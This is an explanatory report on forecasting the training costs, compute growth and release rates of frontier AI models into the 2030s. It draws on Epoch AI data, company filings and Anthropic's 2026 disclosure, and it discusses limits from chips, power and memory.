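# Forecasting the cost of frontier AI models and the rate of new releases in the 2030s

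## What is being forecast, and in which units

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the top of its field when its developer releases it. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. "Top" can mean the highest general capability or the most computation used in training, and these don't always coincide. Forecasting such models for the 2030s means estimating what they will cost to train and run, and how often new ones will appear. People use "the cost of a model" for at least four different sums, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and "new models" for three different counts. As a result, two forecasters who expect the same future can give very different numbers.

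### How a frontier model is made

Before committing to a large training run, researchers train many smaller models to learn which data, designs and training recipes are worth scaling up. The large run starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and treats most other techniques as ways of harnessing the result. Developers call the pretrained model a base model. They grade it by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

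The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. A developer can put the same base model through this stage several times and release several products, so a count of releases can be much higher than a count of base models.

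The balance of training spending has shifted away from pretraining. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy staff put pretraining at 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute at the time the European Union drafted its AI Act. By 2025, the compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing about tenfold every three to five months. An estimate that covers only pretraining misses a growing part of the cost.

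Some computing contributes to a model without being clearly part of its training run. A developer may train a large "teacher" model whose outputs train a smaller one, use other models to write training text, or build separate reward models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. For phi-4, an extreme case, writing synthetic text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. Whether this computing counts toward the cost of the model depends on the definition used. Epoch AI's compute estimates exclude the computing used to generate synthetic data.

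Before release, staff test the model's abilities and check it for dangerous behaviour, which requires spending on salaries and inference (running a trained model to produce output). After release, the developer pays for the inference needed to produce every answer for as long as it offers the model.

### Four costs

The smallest of the four is the final training run, which produces the released model and excludes the experiments and failed attempts before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts computation into dollars with a simple formula. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation.

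cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. Suppose a run uses 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives this figure as the upper limit for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that the largest models may well have used more. An Nvidia H100-class chip peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25 per cent utilisation it performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $225 million. A run five times as large would cost more than $1 billion. Costs in 2026 are therefore on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars, with the very largest runs plausibly in the low billions.

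A developer's yearly R&D compute is much larger than the compute for its final training runs, because it also covers experiments and other training. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 per cent at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, over roughly the following year. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Three companies is a small sample, but final runs were a minority of spending at all three despite their very different budgets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2026 compute commitment for all purposes at about $50 billion, triple the 2025 figure, and the 2025 split between R&D and inference at roughly even. Assuming the same split in 2026, OpenAI's R&D compute for the year is around $25 billion.

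The cost of the final training run and total R&D compute spending can move in opposite directions. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while its R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. R&D spending in company accounts can also be mistaken for compute spending. TechSpot reports OpenAI's R&D spending for 2025 as $19.18 billion, about twice the compute projection, presumably in part because the accounting line also includes salaries.

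Headlines about "a $40 billion training cluster" refer to a third cost, the capital cost of the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that this is typically $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, land, cooling and everything else. The New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic is the biggest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. At $44 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $46 billion.

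A data centre outlasts any single training run, so a run's amortised cost is only its share of the hardware's cost. Suppose that the $30 billion of hardware in a one-gigawatt site lasts five years and that one run occupies all of it for 90 days. The run's amortised cost is then 30 ÷ 5 × 90/365, or about $1.5 billion. A developer renting the same chips would normally pay more, because rent also covers power, buildings and the owner's profit. A run may also share the site with other work. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 filing in which SpaceX describes training its model Grok 5 at the Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

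Serving users is the fourth cost, and the only one that rises directly with popularity. The even split above would put it at about $25 billion for OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the share prospectus cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and $18.8 billion over the first nine months, according to the investor site Sacra. Those sums include more than serving customers, so they are upper limits on that cost. A fair rough estimate for each company is ten billion to a few tens of billions of dollars a year. Better figures may come, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of compute as one of three standing public measures.

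### Three rates

The rate of new releases depends on what counts as new. Epoch AI listed eight language models among OpenAI's releases from spring 2024 to spring 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini, a December preview of o3, and GPT-4.5. OpenAI also released several updates of GPT-4o and a video model. Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI had built all the "o" models on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which leaves three base models among the eight. On that assumption, the release rate was nearly three times the rate of new base models, even without counting the updates.

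Longer records of base models are scarce. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the loss figures OpenAI has published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which appeared in 2022. That is about three models a year, but the number of new base models may be lower, since GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss and may share a base model.

The remaining rate counts only releases that raise the best capability score so far, and it can't be inferred from either of the other two. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates figures from Kaplan's article in which GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index while their pretraining loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137, below the earlier o1. OpenAI therefore raised its best score without a markedly better base model, and also released a better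 base model that didn't raise it.

A count of records also depends on the smallest improvement that qualifies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rises by 14 points a year. If a new record must beat the old one by at least two points, that trend allows at most seven records a year. With no minimum, the count could be several times higher and would mostly reflect how many separate releases developers split their progress into.

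### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithms

Most of the cost-side quantities grow by multiplication. A growth factor of 5× a year means that each year's figure is five times the last. Some people prefer the doubling time, and the conversion needs only logarithms:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (growth factor)

A quantity that grows 5× a year doubles every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 5.2 months, where 0.301 and 0.699 are the base-10 logarithms of 2 and 5. As a check, a year contains about 2.3 doubling periods, and 2^2.3 is about 5. The quantity also gains 0.699 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

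The growth factors below are those of Epoch AI's dashboard as it stood in November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

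The rows are roughly consistent with each other. If compute grows 5× and each dollar buys 1.49× as much of it, spending must grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4×, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5×. The chip row covers new sales, not the total stock of chips in use.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as long as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, which makes a change of pace easy to see. It is also the natural scale for judging errors, on which a forecast of $10 billion is equally wrong whether the actual figure is $1 billion or $100 billion. The ECI is an exception because its recent trend adds points instead of multiplying them, so it has no meaningful doubling time.

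### From a vague question to one with an answer

"Will AI get much more expensive?" is too vague to have an answer that everyone would have to accept. A usable replacement is "the amortised cost of the most expensive final training run finished in 2035, in 2025 dollars". Nearly every word in that phrase helps prevent a later dispute about what was forecast.

"Amortised" excludes both the price of the whole data centre and the rental bill, but the question must still specify the assumed life of the hardware and whether power counts. A workable definition of "final training run", from Denain and Wu, is the compute used to train that model specifically, including pretraining and later stages, with no double counting when a developer releases both a base model and a tuned version. "Most expensive" means the maximum across all developers, which can rise sharply while the typical run stays cheap.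 "Finished" avoids waiting for a release that may never come, but it includes secret runs whose cost outsiders cannot estimate, so the question should specify whether those count. "2025 dollars" means that costs are adjusted for inflation using a named price index. At 2.5 per cent a year, ten years of inflation alone would add 28 per cent.

The question also needs to specify who settles it and when. It could use the central estimate that a named research group has published by the end of 2036, with a fallback if the group no longer exists. For the 2030s, the question should also cover the possibility that developers train their models continuously, so that no run ever finishes. In that case, it could count the compute that went into a model during the twelve months before its release.

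The second example, "new base models released by the five largest developers in 2035", needs a measure of size. Computing capacity is a reasonable choice, but the estimates are imprecise. For December 2025, Epoch AI's explorer gives Meta's frontier lab a median of 996,000 H100-equivalents (one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip), with a 90 per cent interval from 606,000 to 1,638,000. The explorer also covers only five developers, all American-owned, so the question writer must specify whether a Chinese company could enter the list. The list should be fixed on a set date, such as 1 January 2035, so that a merger during the year does not change which developers are counted.

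"New base model" should mean the product of a fresh pretraining run. The question also needs rules for whether a smaller model trained on a larger model's outputs counts separately, and whether a preview open to selected customers counts as "released". Evidence is the hardest part, because developers often don't say which base model a product uses. A sensible default is to count a model as new only if its developer or a tracker named in the question identifies it as new.

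Forecasts of both cost and release rate should be ranges with probabilities, such as a median and an 80 per cent interval. If a forecast is a single number and proves accurate, readers can't tell whether that was luck or good judgment.

### Why the years after 2030 are harder

Up to about 2028, a forecaster can look at data centres that already exist or are under construction. The latest record-setting site in Epoch AI's list of planned data centres is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The trend studies in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also stop at 2028. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so construction of the one that hosts the record training run of 2035 may not start until 2032 or 2033. Until then, forecasters may have no permits or site photographs to work from.

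Supply contracts extend further into the future, but the spending they cover falls quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) breaks down the company's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Spread evenly, that is over $100 billion a year up to 2030 and about $30 billion a year afterwards. The second figure is better read as a minimum than as a forecast, and some of that minimum is not firm, because either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice. Companies' plans also change. OpenAI gave investors a compute figure of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

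Because there is little to observe, a forecast for 2035 rests mainly on an assumed growth factor, and small errors in that factor compound. If two forecasters agree on the cost of the largest run at the end of 2026, but one expects it to grow 3.5× a year and the other 2.5×, their figures will differ by a factor of about four by the end of 2030 and about twenty by the end of 2035. At 3.5× a year for nine years, a $1 billion run becomes a $79 trillion run, which nobody could pay for. The growth factor has to fall before then, and much of the disagreement about the 2030s is about when it will fall.

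## Estimating what a frontier model costs to train today

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) established the methods that forecasters still use. They also still use its growth rate, but its dollar figures are out of date because the newest models it covers are from 2023.

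The researchers, from Epoch AI and Stanford, started with a database of 796 notable machine-learning models. They kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute, then chose those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. "Frontier" here refers to compute, not capability. The sample had 45 models in the June 2024 summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, and 41 in a later revision of the paper.

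### Three ways to price a run

Cottier and colleagues' preferred method adds the amortised cost of hardware to the cost of energy. They charged the training run for the value its chips lost during training, rather than spreading the purchase price evenly over a fixed life as in the earlier example. They assumed that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the pace at which newer chips had been improving on older ones in performance per dollar. At that rate, hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year.

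start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip came on the market)

hardware cost ≈ start value × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. The purchase price has to cover more than the chip. The researchers multiplied a bare chip's price by 1.64 to allow for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers, so a $10,000 chip counts as about $20,000. Energy has its own formula:

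energy cost = electricity price × chip's rated power × average share of that power in use × data centre overhead × chip-hours

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. If training starts as soon as the chip comes on the market, an hour of use costs $1.47 before energy (40,000 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760).

The method is weakest for Google, which doesn't sell its TPU chips, so they have no purchase price. For the fourth-generation TPU, the researchers had a low estimate of $2,203, based on manufacturing cost, and a high estimate of $12,119, based on comparable Nvidia chips. They took the geometric mean, about $5,200.

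A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip in the cloud. The resulting estimates were about twice as high on average, because rent covers more than the hardware.

The third method covers the whole development of a model, including staff. It needs a list of contributors, so the researchers applied it to only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4 to allow for experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation. Then they added pay:

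staff cost = contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development

The median assumption was that most contributors spent 20 per cent of their working time on the model and were paid $330,000 a year, including equity. At those values, GPT-4's 284 contributors would cost about $19 million for each year of work.

GPT-4 had the highest estimated cost in the sample, at $40 million for the hardware and energy used in its final training run, followed by Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost $800 million, twenty times the amortised figure. On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of a final run, the rest of the server 29 per cent, networking 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. Over the full development of the four models, computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent of the cost, staff for 29 to 49 per cent and energy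 for 2 to 6 per cent.

The small share for energy still looks right. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, somewhat below the $44 billion construction figure used earlier, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If everything in it lasts five years, all operating expenses, including energy, are about a tenth of the yearly cost.

### Growth rates that seem to disagree

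Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.0× to 2.9×. Using rental prices instead gave 2.5×, so the choice of method affects the growth estimate much less than the cost estimate for any one model. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected this sooner, saying that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

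Epoch AI has published faster rates since. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies growth of 2.8× a year for the largest models, and the dashboard Epoch AI updated in November 2026 gives 3.5×. Most of the difference probably comes from which models and years are included. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, whose prices they had to guess, their rate rose from 2.4× to 3.0×, or a doubling about every eight months. The sample behind the 2.4× rate also goes back to 2016 and includes systems such as the board-game player AlphaZero and the image generator DALL-E. The dashboard's compute trend covers only frontier language models since 2020, and its cost trend presumably does too.

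The last column below applies each rate to GPT-4's $40 million.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Models and period | Implied cost at the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | 9.5 months | Top ten by compute, 2016–2023 | $1.1 billion |
| 2.8× | 8 months | Largest models, published 2024 | $2.1 billion |
| 3.0× | 7.6 months | Top ten by compute without TPUs, 2016–2023 | $2.6 billion |
| 3.5× | 6.6 months | Frontier language models, probably since 2020 | $4.7 billion |

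GPT-4 was the most expensive model of its time and may have been above the trend, in which case every figure in the last column is too high. Even so, the highest figure is more than four times the lowest after less than four years. A forecaster who takes a growth rate from one sample and a starting cost from another can make an error that large without noticing.

### Pricing a run of 10^26 FLOP

The chip-hour formula from the first section gives a quick estimate for a current model. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation:

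10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish the run in about 29 days. At $2 a chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. The earlier example came to $225 million, 60 per cent more, because it assumed 25 per cent utilisation.

The rental price can move the estimate further. Two dollars a chip-hour is a round number, and large deals in 2026 allow a rough check on it. According to clawdbytes (2026), a blog that summarised an Epoch AI post, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.71 a chip-hour. The actual price must be lower because the deal also includes capacity at Colossus 2. If that capacity were another 150,000 H100-equivalents, for example, the price would be $3.80.

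OpenAI's budget offers a second check. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The company's 2026 compute commitment of about $50 billion, spread over that many chips for a full year, comes to $3.36 a chip-hour. The fleet was growing, so the average for the year is probably lower.

| Price per chip-hour | Basis | 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 10^26 FLOP at 25% utilisation |
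|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | Owned new chips at an illustrative $40,000, without energy | $100 million | $165 million |
| $2.00 | Round rental price | $140 million | $225 million |
| $3.36 | OpenAI's 2026 commitment over 1.7 million H100-equivalents | $240 million | $380 million |
| $5.71 | Upper limit from Anthropic's Colossus deal | $400 million | $640 million |

The highest cost is more than six times the lowest, even though the compute is the same in every row. A price of $2 to $3.50 seems a reasonable estimate for a large developer in 2026, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million to $400 million.

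These prices also show that the amortised method can undervalue older chips. The H100 came out in September 2022. After four years, the depreciation formula values a $40,000 chip at about $11,000 and an hour of its time at 40 cents, far below what developers seem to be paying for equivalent capacity. The formula assumes that owners can easily buy newer, better chips. When chips are scarce, old ones hold their value, and according to Sacra, Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 that it took on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. The twofold cost gap that Cottier and colleagues found between owning and renting may therefore be much wider for older chips now.

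### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, the compute figure in that calculation was also mostly guesswork. That month, in the article that released Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, Kaplan disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with at most 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

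Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, revised his estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN. He had estimated that their initial training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the 8-bit number format FP8. He now supposes it took about a quarter of that, in the 16-bit format BF16. Because an H100 performs 16-bit operations at about half the speed of 8-bit ones, his hardware estimate fell only by half, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. A correction to the FLOP estimate therefore changes the estimated cost proportionally only if the number format stays the same.

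Nesov thinks Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. He uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0. He also suspects that Anthropic trained some Opus models partly on the outputs of a larger model. Counting only the Opus models' own FLOP would leave out the cost of that larger model.

The disclosure also covers only one developer. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX may train their best models with much more compute than Anthropic does, or with less. Outside estimates for their models are now somewhat less certain, because estimators use similar reasoning for every developer, but cutting every estimate by the same factor would be a mistake.

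### Where a forecast should start

The forecast of billion-dollar training runs now looks right to within a factor of a few, though probably somewhat early. On the amortised basis that Cottier and colleagues used, with new H100s at $1.47 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 10^27 FLOP. That is more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used and about three times Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0. He guesses that the larger pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. On the same basis, that run would cost more than $1 billion just after the forecast's deadline, although newer chips would lower its cost. At a rental price of $3.36 an hour, however, $1 billion pays for only about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and another developer could well have used more than that in 2026 without announcing it.

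A reasonable starting estimate for the most expensive final training run of 2026 is about $500 million at rental rates, with an 80 per cent range from $150 million to $2 billion. The $500 million figure corresponds to roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a little over $2 an hour, and the $2 billion figure to Nesov's 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at about the same price. This estimate is a judgement based on one company's disclosure and one commentator's guesses, so forecasts that build on it should use the whole range.

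An error in the starting cost can also distort the growth rate, because the latest model is usually used to estimate both. Suppose the largest run at the end of 2026 had an amortised cost of $300 million instead of the $1.1 billion on the 2.4× trend. If growth continued at 2.4× a year from the lower figure, every later milestone would arrive about a year and a half late. But a rise from $40 million to $300 million over the 3.8 years to the end of 2026 is growth of only 1.7× a year. Extending that rate to the end of 2030 gives $2.5 billion, against $37 billion on the original trend. A less than fourfold difference in starting cost thus becomes a nearly fifteenfold difference by 2030. Two models are too few to fit a trend, but a larger sample has the same problem if its newest estimates are all too high.

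### The final run and the company's compute bill

Company accounts give a much firmer starting point, though they cover a company's spending rather than the cost of training one model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 totalled $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion was R&D compute, $2.7 billion was inference and $2.9 billion was staff and everything else. R&D took about 60 per cent of compute spending. The figures rest on press reports of projections that the company made near the end of the year. Epoch AI derived the inference figure indirectly from the reported gross margin of 40 per cent, assigning the other 60 per cent of the $4.5 billion in revenue to inference.

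Anthropic's share prospectus has since provided better data. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Revenue grew enormously between the two periods, but R&D still took most of the compute.

Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that this was 58 per cent of revenue, up from about 48 per cent in the second quarter. The same amount would pay for seventy training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each.

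Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3× a year. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, which does work out at slightly over 4× a year. Some of that growth reflects higher prices, though. Expensive short-term compute accounted for $5 billion, about half of the third-quarter bill, so Anthropic's computing capacity probably grew more slowly than its spending.

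Most R&D compute goes into experiments and other research, not final training runs. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $480 million for all of that year's models. Total R&D compute was therefore about ten times the compute of the final runs. Cottier and colleagues used a much lower factor, 1.2 to 4, to get from a final run to full development. They based it largely on GPT-3 and two open models of similar size, and it covers the work behind one model, whereas OpenAI's total covers all of its research.

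Applying OpenAI's share to Anthropic gives a rough test of the December disclosure. If Anthropic also spent 9.6 per cent of its $4.1 billion of R&D compute on final runs in 2025, it had about $390 million for all of them, enough for nearly three runs of 10^26 FLOP at $2 a chip-hour. A developer with that budget and several releases a year would have to keep most of its runs below 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with what Kaplan wrote about the following year's models.

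The largest run's share of a company's total compute spending is unlikely to stay fixed, so multiplying the total by a constant share is an unreliable way to forecast that run's cost. If total compute spending grows 4× a year while the cost of the largest run grows 2.4×, the run's share shrinks by 40 per cent a year, to about an eighth of its original level after four years. Forecasts therefore need separate growth rates for company spending and the cost of a final run. Using Anthropic's 4× for both would greatly overstate the cost of training a single model in the 2030s.

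## Projecting training compute against chips, power and data

Two identities do most of the work in projecting the cost of a final training run. The first splits the run's compute into four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

The growth rates of the four factors multiply in the same way. Utilisation is already around 25 to 40 per cent and can't exceed 100, so lasting growth has to come from more chips, faster chips or longer runs. The second identity turns compute into money:

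cost growth = compute growth ÷ price-performance growth

At current rates that gives the 3.4× a year calculated earlier.

Epoch AI calculated its price-performance growth rate, 1.49× a year with a 90 per cent interval of 1.36 to 1.66, from purchases of 24 kinds of AI chip between 2023 and 2025. That uncertainty alone puts cost growth anywhere from 3.0× to 3.7× a year, a sixfold difference after nine years. The gains also come in jumps. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The long-run rate looks steadier. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as much computation, a 37-fold gain in price-performance, or about 1.49× a year.

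These are purchase prices, and renters don't always share in the gain. GPU rental prices rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Extending the trend to 2035

A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at the end of 2026, using the lower of the rental estimates above. If that figure grew 2.4× a year for nine years, it would reach about $370 billion. At 3.5× a year, it would reach about $11 trillion, around a tenth of the world's current annual output. Starting from the $500 million central estimate for the year's most expensive run would make both results 3.6 times larger.

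If training compute grew 5× a year for nine years, it would increase by a factor of two million, from 10^26 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a year-long run would need 16 billion of them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Training in 8-bit numbers would halve the requirement to 8 billion, still about 400 times that total.

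So the trend has to bend before 2035. Where it bends depends on which limit the largest runs reach first.

### How long a run can last

Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs, and this source of growth will run out first. A developer that starts a run earlier gets more training time but commits to the chips and methods available at the start. Suppose the deadline is fixed and technology improves at a continuous rate g per year. The useful training done by the deadline is then proportional to T × e^(−gT), where T is the length of the run in years. This is largest when T = 1/g.

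If only chips improve, at 1.49× a year, g is 0.40 and the best length for a training run is two and a half years. If better training methods contribute a further factor of 3 a year (an illustrative figure), g rises to 1.5 and the faster progress shortens the best length to eight months.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates how fast training compute would grow if training runs stopped getting longer. Training compute for leading language models grew 4.8× a year from 2020. If every run had been the same length, it would have grown 3.2× a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.3× to 4.3×. The interval is wide because only 19 models had usable estimates of both compute and duration. Runs had been lengthening by about 1.4× a year, and at that pace they would last a year by around March 2029. That date is only a rough guide, since the study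 gives one interval of 2028 to 2030 and another of 2026 to 2036.

Developers may stop earlier, because competitors would release several rounds of models during a year-long run. In a forecast made with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expects run length to grow only 10 to 20 per cent a year through 2030. Lengthening runs from 100 days to a full year would give only a one-time increase in compute of less than fourfold. At 3.2× a year, the second identity gives cost growth of about 2.1× a year, well below the current 3.5×.

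### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until the end of the decade. The researchers examined power, chips, data and latency (unavoidable delays in computation) separately. For power and chips, they projected the supply in 2030 and assumed that one developer could devote roughly 10 to 40 per cent of it to a single run lasting two to nine months. They then converted that share into FLOP using expected improvements in hardware. Because most inputs were uncertain, they gave each a range and ran simulations.

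| Limit | Projected for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Current networks, with larger batches for larger models | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

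The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be physically feasible by 2030, with power the most likely limit, followed by chips. Extrapolating the trend gives the same figure, since the largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by about 4,000. The study did not assess whether anyone would pay for such a run.

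The largest training run in Epoch AI's published figures is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that is still the record at the end of 2026, training compute would have to grow 4.5× a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. It would have to grow 6.7× a year if the starting point were 10^26 FLOP, which Anthropic gives as the ceiling for most of its 2026 models. At the $140 million price, and with four more years of price-performance gains, a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run would cost about $57 billion.

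Existing hardware could support larger training runs than these figures suggest. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Devoted to one run for 150 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times Grok 4's total. Developers use such sites to run experiments, serve customers and rent out capacity, so a shortage of chips in one place isn't keeping final runs near 10^26 FLOP. A developer could complete a much larger run within a year or two without waiting for new chips.

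### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines three scarce components. Logic dies do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies them with data, and advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for the data to arrive in time. Most of this packaging uses a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the bottleneck has moved among the three components.

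Packaging was the first bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC increased its capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, taking the midpoints of ranges collected by Epoch AI. This growth was well above the planned 60 per cent a year cited in the 2024 study. However, I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore* warns that packaging may remain a bottleneck through 2028, with a successor technology reaching mass production around 2029.

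Memory then became the tightest constraint. The three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63 per cent of AI chip component costs by late 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

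The supply of advanced logic chips has constrained AI less than the supply of memory and packaging, but that will probably change. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. They could get more logic production by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but their share can grow only about eightfold before AI takes nearly all of it.

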